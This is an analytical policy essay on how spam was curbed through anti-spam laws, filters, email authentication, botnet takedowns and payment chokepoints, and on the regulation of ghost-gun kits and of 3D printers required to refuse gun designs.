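ITBusiness.ca's *CASL reduces spam received by Americans, but not Canadians* reports that spam's share of the email Canadians received barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.6%, and concludes that the amount of spam they received did not change significantly. But if their total email fell by 29% while spam's share stayed the same, the amount of spam must also have fallen by about 29%, unless the figures cover different periods. For every 100 emails Canadians used to get, they would now get about 5 fewer spam messages and 24 fewer other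 emails.

Canada's opt-in rule may have had its largest effect on companies that were not spammers. Many people would welcome this, though some of the missing email may have been useful to recipients. Cloudmark found the law ineffective against professional spammers who sold bootleg medicines and diet pills. Because 78% of the spam sent from Canada went to the United States, much of the benefit of any Canadian reduction went to Americans. The United States was also the source of 53% of the spam Canadians received.

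These comparisons have no control group. Cloudmark compared email before and after the law, but could not measure what would have happened in Canada without it. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology reviewed the law in 2017. Its report, *Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation*, recounts that witnesses disagreed about whether the law or better filters had reduced Canadian spam. A consumer advocate told the committee that they were "largely in the dark," because the law did not require anyone to publish data on spam volume.

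One better sign for Canada's anti-spam law is that the country had seven of the world's top 100 spamming operations when the law took effect and none by 2019, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's anti-spam legislation*. Those operations may have closed or just moved. In the first three years, the main regulator conducted just over 30 investigations, which led to 22 warning letters and a handful of penalties. That seems too little enforcement to have driven out all seven, although the threat of large penalties may have persuaded some to leave.

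The law was expensive for ordinary senders. Witnesses estimated that complying cost small and medium-sized businesses $1,300 to $25,000 and the largest organizations millions. Companies had to record each person's consent and track when it expired, which could be after six months or two years depending on how they obtained it. Many senders did not know whether a newsletter or a message with a company logo counted as commercial.

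Supporters of the law answered that it had improved marketing. Between 2014 and 2017, the share of commercial messages that reached the intended recipient rose from 79% to 90%, and the share that people opened and read rose from 26% to 32%. One would expect both increases if companies were writing mainly to people who wanted to hear from them.

CASL was also supposed to let recipients sue from July 2017, without having to prove that a message had harmed them. Businesses and charities feared class actions over honest mistakes, and the government suspended the provision before it took effect. Canada therefore did not test the combination of an opt-in rule and enforcement by recipients, which Coyne faults Congress for rejecting.

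## What kept spam out of inboxes?

Mail providers kept spam out of inboxes mostly with filters they built and ran themselves. Spammers never stopped sending it. *Spam and phishing in 2025*, a report by the security company Kaspersky, puts spam at 44.99% of the world's email that year, only 2.28 percentage points less than in 2024, and at 52.87% in November. At the year's average rate, a filter that stops 95% of spam and delivers all other mail would leave an inbox with about 4% spam.

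### How a filter works

The receiving provider first decides whether to accept a message. It looks up the network address of the computer offering the message and refuses the connection if that address has recently sent a lot of spam. Some internet providers told the Federal Trade Commission in 2005 that they turned away more than 80% of incoming email this way. The check takes little computing power because the provider doesn't have to examine the message.

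A content filter then scores whatever gets through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of this email is spam, and that the phrase "no prescription" appears in 2% of spam and 0.02% of other email. A message with the phrase is then 100 times as likely to be spam as not. If it also links to a website registered yesterday, as 10% of spam and 1% of other email do, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1, provided the two signs are independent. Real filters combine far more signs and set their weights using past mail. The provider delivers the message, puts it in a junk folder or deletes it, depending on the score.

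Recipients supply the third kind of information. Each click on "report spam" gives the provider a new example to learn from and counts against the sender. This works best for a large provider. If a campaign reaches a million of its customers and the first hundred report it, the provider can move the other copies to junk folders before most people see them.

In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted email addresses online to attract spam. They tested two free mail services, and one stopped 86% of the spam while the other stopped 95%.

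Internet providers can also stop spam from leaving their networks. Hijacked computers usually sent it straight to the recipient's mail server, bypassing their own provider's. Some providers blocked port 25, the channel these computers used, and limited how many emails each customer could send. One told the FTC that these steps had reduced spam from hijacked computers on its network almost to zero. But there were about 10,000 internet providers worldwide, and a provider that blocks outgoing spam mainly protects other companies' customers.

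### Proving who sent a message

Email's original design lets a sender put any address he likes in the "From" line. Three standards now make false addresses easier to detect:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
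- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the receiver checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

Without DMARC, a spammer could pass the first two checks with his own domain while showing the reader the bank's address. Like signed caller ID, these checks don't prove that the sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly. But they let providers attach a reputation to a domain, which is harder to hide behind than a constantly changing set of hijacked computers. The FTC helped organize a conference on authentication in 2004, and in 2005 it told Congress that authentication combined with reputation scores was the most promising way to end spammers' anonymity.

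For years, senders could ignore these standards with few consequences. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them in February 2024, and Microsoft began requiring authentication from large senders to its consumer accounts in May 2025. Anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must use all three standards, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep spam reports below 0.3%. Google expects senders to honor unsubscribe requests within two days, while the CAN-SPAM Act allows ten business days. A marketer who breaks Google's rules may also lose access to more than a billion inboxes, while breaking the law carries a small chance of a lawsuit.

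Spammers have found ways to exploit other senders' good reputations. In one trick that Kaspersky describes, a scammer writes his pitch into a Google Forms survey, then fills in the survey himself and gives the victim's email address as his own. Google automatically emails the victim a confirmation that includes the pitch. The message comes from Google, so most filters classify it as authentic.

### What one spam campaign earned

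*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often people tried to buy something after receiving spam from a real campaign. The spam came from Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines to the computers that did the mailing. The researchers infected some of their own machines so that eight of them became intermediaries. As the orders passed through, they replaced the links to the spammers' online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy. They added no spam to what Storm was already sending, except for messages to their own test accounts. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but got an error message when they tried to pay.

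The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of roughly 40 to 50%, so a spammer earned at most $49 per sale. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, a spammer needed about one sale per 610,000 messages to break even, and the actual rate was 20 times lower. A spammer who hired others to send the messages would have spent almost $28,000 to earn less than $1,400.

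Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suspected that its operators were working for themselves and that their main cost was the labor of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's sales at about $7,000 a day. That figure is rough because it rests on only 28 orders, and chance alone could have changed it by a third in either direction. The researchers also warned against applying their rates to other spam. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to get people to run a program rather than spend money, and one person ran it for every 265,000 messages.

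The study also shows that filtering was uneven. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the campaign's messages would have reached an inbox, which seems too few to have produced 10,522 visits. Most of the visitors probably used mail systems with weaker filters, or opened the messages in their junk folders. Good filters at the largest providers can therefore protect most people without making spam unprofitable.

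### Why email has no postage

A charge of a hundredth of a cent per email would have made the pharmacy campaign unprofitable. The total charge would have been more than 12 times the campaign's sales, which came to less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would have paid only a dollar a year.

Some proposals would have charged senders money, and others would have made their computers do extra work. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. Bill Gates, who favored ideas of this kind, predicted in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years.

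The main difficulty with email postage was that spammers used other people's computers. If senders had to pay for each message, the owner of a hijacked computer might get the bill. Postage could instead take the form of computing work, but spammers had plenty of computing time. If each message had required ten seconds of work, the 31,348 computers that sent Storm's pharmacy spam could each have done their share in about 31 hours, or little more than an hour a day over the campaign. A charity mailing a newsletter to a million subscribers from one server would have needed 116 days. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in a 2004 paper that any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop some legitimate senders.

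Email postage would also have been hard to introduce. Phone companies already billed for each call, but email had no billing system, and collecting a hundredth of a cent could easily cost more than the charge itself. The first provider to refuse unpaid mail would have lost messages from nearly everyone its customers knew. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo adopted a voluntary version, in which companies paid a firm called Goodmail up to about a cent per message for reliable delivery. Ordinary email remained free, so the fees would not have deterred spammers. Critics also feared that senders who couldn't pay would get worse service. Goodmail closed in 2011.

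### Four months without McColo

On November 11, 2008, the Californian hosting company McColo went offline when its two internet providers disconnected it. McColo's customers included the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints to McColo had achieved little, but the providers acted after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Without instructions from their controllers, the hijacked computers stopped sending spam.

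Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, measured a fall of about 60% and noted that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. It thought the smallest falls were probably reported by places that counted spam only after these lists had blocked much of it. People with good filters may therefore have noticed a smaller drop than the headlines suggested.

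Clayton found some support for this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the closure, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day because the addresses did not exist. Afterwards, it rejected about 50,000 a day for that reason. Spam from blocklisted computers also fell by a larger percentage than the total. But spam that only the content filter could catch fell too, so the closure also removed some messages that were harder to block.

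Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam was back to its old volume by the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection. MessageLabs dated the recovery to February, according to eWeek. If spam fell by 70% and recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the old volume. That is a lot of spam to stop by having two companies cancel a customer's service. The result may be hard to repeat, because Google suspected that spammers were rebuilding their botnets to survive the loss of a single host.

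### The banks behind the pharmacies

A spammer who sells goods needs a way to take payment, which turned out to be harder to replace than a server. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The 76 payments they could trace went through 13 banks. When they weighted sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. The 95% figure assumes that all of a seller's websites used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases they checked.

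A new domain name cost as little as a dollar, while opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Banks that accepted risky sellers commonly held back 10% of the sellers' revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost his account could lose that money too.

Visa tightened its rules on such sellers in 2011, and brand owners began to order counterfeits of their own products, trace the bank that handled the payment and complain to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that one determined campaign had devastated credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against pharmacies did less damage, though some pharmacies closed and others lost orders.

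Sellers adapted here too. According to Krebs on Security, Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, said that a few software sellers survived by dropping the brand whose owner was complaining. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* explains that payment processors serving counterfeiters also began to screen out test purchases. These findings concern sales, and it is less clear how much spam disappeared as a result. Blocking payments also doesn't stop spammers who steal passwords, because they don't need merchant accounts.

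### What filtering costs

Filters sometimes block mail that people want. Lyris, an email marketing company, found that American providers wrongly filtered 3.3% of legitimate messages in early 2005 and 1.4% a few months later. If 45% of email is spam, a filter that stops 95% of it and has the lower error rate blocks about one legitimate message for every three spam messages it misses. Deleting three spam messages takes a few seconds, but the blocked message could be a job offer or a test result, and a junk folder helps only if the recipient checks it.

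Authentication causes errors of its own. Discussion lists often alter a message before passing it on, which can break the signature used to authenticate it. In 2014, Yahoo told other providers to reject unauthenticated mail from its domain, so many messages its users sent to these lists bounced.

Filtering also favors large providers, which see more spam and receive more user reports. Someone who runs a small mail server depends on Google and Microsoft to accept his messages and may get little explanation if they refuse. This gives a few companies considerable power over who can reach the public. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its fundraising appeals to spam folders. A federal judge dismissed the case.

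Some of the abuse may also have moved elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues describe online sellers that paid commissions to anyone who brought in customers through email, search results, blogs or social networks. An advertiser whose email no longer got through could keep working for the same seller through another of these channels. In 2025, Kaspersky found scammers using Google Calendar invitations to draw people into WhatsApp conversations, and many others trying to steal WhatsApp and Telegram accounts. But as with phone fraudsters who turned to texts, these scammers might have started using those services anyway.

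### Did public rules help?

In its 2005 report to Congress, the FTC called the CAN-SPAM Act effective but conceded that better filtering might explain more of the decline in spam than the law did, according to a news story about the report (Mark, 2005, *FTC*). *FTC says CAN SPAM is working. Are they kidding?* (2005), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, objected that its author had seen no drop in the spam arriving at his own mail server. Both could be right, because spam can keep arriving at a server while less of it reaches the inbox. Surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share of email users who said spam annoyed them fell from 77% to 67% in the law's first year, but Pew did not link this to any particular cause.

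The law's requirement of accurate routing information did little by itself, since investigators still had to find whoever had falsified it. Authentication lets a mail server detect many false addresses automatically. The opt-out rule probably helped filtering more. Once most retailers let people unsubscribe, providers could treat senders who didn't as suspicious, and they later made the requirement stricter. The White House's intellectual property coordinator also helped negotiate the payment agreements between brand owners and card networks, and trademark law gave the brand owners grounds to complain. McColo's suppliers, however, disconnected it without any law or court order requiring them to.

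The government's most important contribution may have been to let email providers block what they liked. The CAN-SPAM Act did not require them to deliver email that complied with it. A 1996 law also protects companies that act in good faith to block material they consider objectionable. In 2008 a federal judge in Illinois relied on that law to reject a suit against Comcast by a marketer whose email it had blocked. Without this freedom, a provider might have had to defend its filter in court against every sender who claimed to be legitimate. But an honest business has little legal recourse if a provider blocks its email by mistake.

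## What happened after gun kits were regulated like guns?

In 2022 the federal government and California began to regulate gun kits much like finished guns, and the largest kit maker closed two years later. Police in California have since found far fewer homemade guns without serial numbers, while the number of other guns they recover has hardly changed. The new rules and lawsuits against sellers probably caused part of the decline. But the national count of such homemade guns was higher in 2023 than in 2021, and the federal rule is still being disputed in court.

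### How kits avoided background checks

Federal law requires a license to make or sell guns as a business, but not to make one for personal use. Anyone who may legally own a gun can generally build one at home, although some states restrict this. *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, 2024) explains that hobbyists were building guns at home long before the kit industry grew. They could start with a frame (for a handgun) or a receiver (for a rifle), the part that holds the firing mechanism. US law treats this part as a firearm even with nothing attached to it, so licensed companies sold it with a serial number and a background check.

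Before a sale, the dealer submits the buyer's details for a background check, and the authorities look for a felony conviction, a domestic violence order or anything else that bars the buyer from owning a gun. About 0.7% of people who try to buy from a dealer in California fail the check, according to the office's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026). After a crime, police can use the serial number to trace the gun through sales records to its first buyer, who may be a suspect, a witness or a trafficker.

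Kit companies sold nearly finished frames and receivers, often with all the other parts, and argued that nothing in the box was legally a firearm. One seller advertised a frame "specifically designed to straddle the line" between a firearm and a do-it-yourself project. Buyers did not have to pass a background check or show identification. In 2011 a man in California failed a background check when he tried to buy a gun. Two years later he killed five people in Santa Monica with a rifle that investigators believed he had assembled from parts, including an unfinished receiver.

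Kits reduced the skill, time and scrutiny involved in getting a gun more than they reduced the price. The Trace, a news organization that covers gun violence, reported that many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble and required no more skill than assembling store-bought furniture. But a homemade gun often cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as a cheap factory-made pistol. Someone who could pass a background check therefore gained little by buying a kit, while someone who couldn't no longer had to find a person willing to sell him a gun illegally.

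### The rise in recoveries

A ghost gun is a privately made firearm with no serial number. Police departments report guns they recover to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law and traces guns for them. These reports included 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, according to *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024). The figure reached 27,490 in 2023, according to *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026).

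Between 2017 and 2021, California accounted for 12% of all guns that police submitted for tracing but 55% of the ghost guns. Ghost guns spread earlier and faster in states with strict gun laws, probably because more people there wanted a way around those laws (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023, *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*). A single company, Polymer80, made the main parts of 88% of the ghost guns whose manufacturer ATF could identify, though ATF could identify the manufacturer of fewer than half.

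A gun that police recover may not have been used to hurt anyone. De Biasi and colleagues examined 3,147 ghost guns that police in Los Angeles and San Diego had linked to crimes. About 74% were linked to a weapons offense, such as carrying a gun illegally, and 15% to a violent crime.

Enforcement may also explain part of the rise. From 2019, California required owners of homemade guns to get serial numbers for them, so police could seize a gun just because it had none. Laqueur and colleagues therefore looked separately at guns recovered from violent crimes. They estimated that in 2021 homemade guns made up about 20% of all guns police recovered in California, and 13% of those from violent crimes. Even 13% was a large increase from almost none in 2015.

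### Rules for the companies that sold kits

California first tried to regulate the people who built the guns. From July 2018, anyone who made a gun at home had to pass a background check and apply to the state for a serial number. The state received applications for 7,784 guns through 2023, while police recovered 37,064 ghost guns over the same years. The gap is unsurprising, because a person who builds a gun to avoid a background check has no reason to request one.

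Most of a broader set of California laws took effect on June 30, 2022. They generally ban the sale of unfinished frames and receivers and the possession of guns without serial numbers. By late 2024, 15 states and the District of Columbia had laws requiring serial numbers on gun parts and background checks for buyers.

The federal rule took effect in August 2022. It applies to kits that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working gun, and to some partly finished frames and receivers. Sellers need a license and must put a serial number on the product, run a background check and keep a record of the sale. Licensed dealers must also put a serial number on any homemade gun they acquire. The rule still allows anyone who may legally own a gun to buy a kit and finish it at home.

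California, several of its cities and survivors of shootings also sued kit companies. According to court documents, one company sold more than 200,000 kits into the state in about six years, before lawsuits and new laws stopped it. Polymer80 had effectively closed by 2024, which The Trace attributed to lawsuits and the federal rule. Smoking Gun's *Glock Named Top Manufacturer of Crime Guns in California* reports that the company dissolved that August.

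Kit companies were much easier to regulate than phone fraudsters or spammers. They had names and addresses, they advertised openly, and one of them supplied much of the market. In that respect they resembled the three banks that handled most payments for goods advertised by spam.

### Fewer ghost guns in California

California keeps the most useful figures because it records ordinary guns and ghost guns in the same way. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) gives these counts of guns that police recovered:

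| Year | Ghost guns | Guns with serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,593 | 42,822 |
| 2020 | 5,579 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 10,969 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 10,194 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 8,471 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | 8,345 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | 6,940 | 46,288 |

From 2021 to 2025, police recoveries of ghost guns fell by 37%, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by 2%. The timing fits the new rules fairly well. Police recovered 2,755 ghost guns in the second quarter of 2022, close to the record of 2,894, and the state laws took effect on the last day of that quarter. The largest quarterly drop came between the third and fourth quarters of that year. But ghost gun recoveries barely fell in 2024, and in 2025 they were still more than four times as high as in 2019.

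Accounts of the decline often cite two other percentages, which differ because they cover different places and periods. The count of ghost guns fell 23% statewide from 2021 to 2023 (from 10,877 to 8,340 in the data available at the time) and 28% in the city of Los Angeles from 2022 to 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns in California* (2024) gives a third figure, a 20.6% fall from 2021 to 2023, because it counts every gun without a serial number, including antiques and guns whose numbers someone had removed.

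Late reports are a bigger problem. In July 2025 the state had counted 9,249 guns without serial numbers for 2024, according to KEYT's *California Department of Justice releases latest gun tracing report* (2025). A year later the count for 2024 was 10,208, or 10% higher. With the new count, ghost guns fell 24% from 2021 to 2024, rather than the 31% Smoking Gun reported. If the 2025 count also rises by 10%, the decline since 2021 will be about 30% rather than 37%, which is still large.

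### Ten cities

The Trace collected counts from three police departments and from a brief that 20 cities filed in support of the federal rule. It put the fall in Baltimore at 25%, but the raw counts give 33%. Recalculating the change for every city that gave counts produces this table:

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 | −33% |
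| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| New York | 436 | 400 | −8% |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |
| Boston | 104 | 86 | −17% |
| Newark | 64 | 39 | −39% |
| Hartford | 58 | 37 | −36% |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% |

The combined total fell by 18%, from 2,885 to 2,363. Pennsylvania had no statewide ghost gun law at the time, so the federal rule may explain more of the decline in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh than elsewhere.

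Most of the counts come from cities that joined the Supreme Court case to support the rule because ghost guns had surged there, so the cities in the table are not a fair sample of the country. Numbers often fall after an unusual peak whether or not the law changes. The table also has no figures for ordinary guns, so it can't show whether police in these cities were recovering fewer guns of every kind.

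### Why the national count kept rising

The national count was 43% higher in 2023 than in 2021, even though California's fell. Subtracting California's own figures from ATF's suggests that recoveries in the rest of the country more than doubled, from about 8,300 to 19,000. This estimate is rough because ATF and California keep separate databases, but the difference between the databases is much too small to explain the increase.

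The rise is evidence that the federal rule didn't have a quick, large effect nationwide, but it doesn't show that the rule failed. The rule had been in force for only 16 months by the end of 2023, and most of the increase could have come before it took effect. Police departments were also learning to recognize ghost guns, which often look like factory-made pistols, and may have reported more of those they found. The rule also did nothing about kits that people already owned, and De Biasi and colleagues warned that resales of those kits would be very hard to detect.

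### What owners said in a survey

Fletcher and colleagues surveyed nearly 13,000 adults in December 2024 rather than studying guns in police custody. Of those adults, 138 owned at least one privately made firearm. The researchers estimated from the survey that 2.9 million American adults owned about 10 million such guns, roughly half of them without serial numbers.

Among people who had acquired their latest homemade gun in the two years before the survey, 67% said they had gone through a background check for it, compared with 45% of those who had acquired their latest one earlier. The two-year period began in December 2022, about four months after the federal rule took effect, so the increase is in the direction the rule's supporters would expect.

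The comparison is based on just 40 recent buyers and 91 earlier ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 82% for the recent group and 34% to 57% for the earlier one, and the difference barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. The share of guns with serial numbers also rose, from 54% to 69%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. People who built a gun to hide it may also have been unwilling to tell a survey company about it.

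If the increase is real, the same people may have begun to accept background checks, or some of those who wanted to avoid checks may have stopped buying kits, which would raise the share of checked buyers among those who remained. Either change would be a success for the rule. People paid similar amounts in both periods, with most paying $400 or less, so the rule may have exposed buyers to more scrutiny without making the guns much more expensive.

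### Did the rules cause the decline?

Something specific to ghost guns must explain most of the decline in ghost gun recoveries, because recoveries of ordinary guns stayed nearly level. A general decline in gun crime, or in police work, should have reduced both. Gun violence was falling overall, with California's firearm homicide rate dropping by 35% between 2021 and 2024. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention gives much of the credit to programs that work with people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. The end of the pandemic may also have helped.

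The decline in ghost guns doesn't appear to come from police recording them as factory-made guns with the serial number removed. That category would then have grown, but it shrank by about a third between 2021 and 2025, and so did the total for all guns without serial numbers. Some ghost guns carry fake serial numbers, however, and police may count them as ordinary guns. An increase in fakes would make the decline look larger than it was.

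Criminals may also have switched to ordinary guns. If a factory-made gun had replaced every missing ghost gun, recoveries of guns with serial numbers would have risen by about 4,000 between 2021 and 2025. They fell by about 900, or 2%, which is evidence against complete replacement. But firearm homicide fell by a third, so one might have expected a larger drop. Some people who would once have bought a kit may have bought a trafficked gun instead. The evidence that the rules reduced ghost guns is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced shootings.

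It is even harder to tell which measure worked. California's laws and the federal rule took effect within two months of each other, while kit companies were fighting lawsuits. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, told The Trace that sales would not have dropped so much if most customers had just enjoyed building guns. He concluded that many wanted to avoid gun laws, often because they were traffickers. His claim that many wanted to avoid gun laws is plausible, but some lawful owners also dislike giving the government a record of what they own. Sales to hobbyists would also drop if the main supplier closed or their state banned the kits.

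### The Supreme Court and the word "readily"

Gun owners and kit sellers challenged the federal rule in 2022. They argued that Congress had given ATF authority over frames and receivers, not over objects that might become them. The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule while the case continued, then upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Federal law defines a firearm to include a weapon that someone can readily convert to fire a shot. The majority held that at least some kits meet this definition and that at least some unfinished frames already count as frames.

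Justice Clarence Thomas objected that Congress had mentioned conversion when it defined a weapon but not when it listed frames and receivers. This is a serious argument, because a gap in a law may be a good reason for Congress to amend it without giving an agency the power to fill it. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, so they lost once the Court found some products that ATF could lawfully regulate. The Court did not decide whether ATF could regulate every other product, which left room for further suits.

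In April 2026 the Trump administration decided to keep the rule. That August a federal judge in Texas ruled against some of its provisions in a case involving Defense Distributed, which sells equipment and parts for making guns at home. The judge permanently barred ATF from enforcing those provisions against the company and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic*. The order covers only named products, so the rule still applies to other sellers and kits, but more people could gain the order's protection by joining the foundation.

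Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, an article for a gun-rights website, welcomed the decision as a challenge to vague terms such as "readily" in gun laws. ATF's definition of the word takes account of the time, skill, equipment and expense needed to finish a gun. In effect, the law treats a kit as a gun once it is easy enough to finish. This is a sensible way to regulate homemade guns, which became a problem because they were easy to make. But a seller may not know whether he is committing a crime until a court weighs all the factors. An exact test would be fairer to him, but companies could design products to fall just outside it, as callers did with the definition of an autodialer.

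A more fundamental challenge, to the licensing of gun dealers itself, may be coming. A Louisiana jury had convicted Jeremiah Deare of conspiring to deal in guns without a license. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Deare* that the Second Amendment's right to keep and bear arms covers gun sales. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the licensing law is constitutional. The 2022 rule extends the requirements for gun dealers to kit sellers, so a ruling against those requirements would affect far more than kits.

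### What lawful owners lose

Gun owners can fairly point out that very few homemade guns turn up in crimes. The survey's estimate of 4.9 million guns without serial numbers is about 180 times the number that police recovered in 2023. The federal rule places little burden on the lawful majority, because they can still buy a kit after the same check as for any other gun. California's law burdens them more, because it generally bans possession of a gun without a serial number, even one that its owner built years ago for target shooting.

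They can also argue that criminals have plenty of other ways to get guns. In a 2016 national survey of prisoners who had carried a gun during their offense, which Laqueur and colleagues cite, 43% had got it on the illicit market and 25% from family or friends. Even at the peak in 2021, ghost guns made up less than a fifth of the guns that police recovered in California.

Serial numbers are also less useful than they might seem. In 2025 California could match only 37.5% of recovered guns with serial numbers to a sale or other transaction in its own records, partly because many of the guns came from other states. ATF can trace some of the rest. These objections are reasons to expect less benefit from regulating kits, but they are stronger against a ban on possession than against a background check, which burdens a lawful buyer little.

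The federal rule also has much less effect on people who make the frame themselves. Fletcher and colleagues estimated that 16% of privately made firearms were made with a 3D printer, and warned that cheaper printers could reverse the trend toward serial numbers.

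## Can machines be required to refuse a harmful job?

Some image-editing software has refused to open pictures of banknotes since the early 2000s. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that may eventually require 3D printers to refuse to make guns. Neither law has forced a printer to block anything yet. New York's requirement lapses if a working group finds it infeasible, and California's depends on a technical standard that nobody has written. Guns are also much harder for a machine to recognize than banknotes.

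### How software came to recognize money

Counterfeiting once took a printer's skill and equipment, but color copiers and then home scanners let amateurs try it. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of industrial countries, set up a study group on the problem, according to Currency News. In May 2000 their governors authorized a system to deter counterfeiting with personal computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now includes 36 central banks.

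The system relies on a digital watermark, a pattern in a banknote's artwork that software can detect. When someone tries to capture or open an image of a protected note, the software checks for a watermark and refuses if it finds one, so it doesn't have to judge whether the picture looks like money.

The Federal Reserve asked the industry for help and offered its banknote-detection code for free, GCN (2004) reported. Adobe put it in Photoshop. The Fed would not say how many other companies used it, because it had signed confidentiality agreements. According to the central banks, every company that adopted the code did so voluntarily, so the banknote system is a precedent for machines that refuse a job, but not for a law requiring them to refuse.

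The evidence that the detectors reduced counterfeiting is weak. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that counterfeiting remains low overall even though technology has made it easier. But it describes the detectors as only one layer of protection. Central banks also print notes with features that are hard to copy, and cashiers check for them. A good test would compare the number of digitally made fakes before and after the detectors spread, or between notes with and without the watermark. Secrecy about which products contain the detector makes such a test difficult for outsiders.

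Whatever its effect, the system was fairly easy to introduce, for three reasons. First, central banks design the notes, so they could add a mark for machines to find, and a counterfeiter has to copy a real note to make a convincing fake. Second, the banks had to persuade only the companies behind the main copiers, scanners and image programs, and gave them the code for free. Third, few people have a lawful need for a good copy of a banknote. A filmmaker or a teacher might want one, but most people would never notice the restriction.

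### New York's working group

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget. It bans the sale or delivery of a 3D printer without blocking technology, which must check every design before printing and reject those that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. The ban comes at the end of a series of steps in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*:

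- State agencies and the state university had 90 days, until late August 2026, to convene a working group of experts.
- The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against people disabling the technology.
- The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services then has nine months to issue rules.
- The ban takes effect one year after the rules.

If each step takes as long as the law allows, the ban will begin around May 2029. But if the working group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group finds that it is.

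The New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) defines a 3D printer broadly enough to include computer-controlled machines that cut a part out of a solid block, so it covers machine shops as well as hobbyists. The law's only exemption is for buyers who hold both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license, and they must first get written permission from the attorney general.

The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and order the seller to return the money, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The law also sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but it applies only to "gun industry members," which the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) defines as businesses that deal in guns, ammunition, accessories, parts or digital gun files. That definition seems to exclude most printer companies.

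The same budget also restricts people directly by making it a misdemeanor, with some exceptions, to give digital gun files to someone who lacks the two licenses. That provision took effect in late August 2026 and did not depend on anyone inventing a detector.

### California's missing standard

The first version of California's AB 2047 was much stricter. It required the state's Department of Justice to begin certifying detection software by January 2028, banned the sale of 3D printers without it from March 2029, and made it a crime to disable the software. In August 2026 legislators replaced the fixed deadlines with a condition, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The version that became law on September 26 no longer makes it a crime to disable the software.

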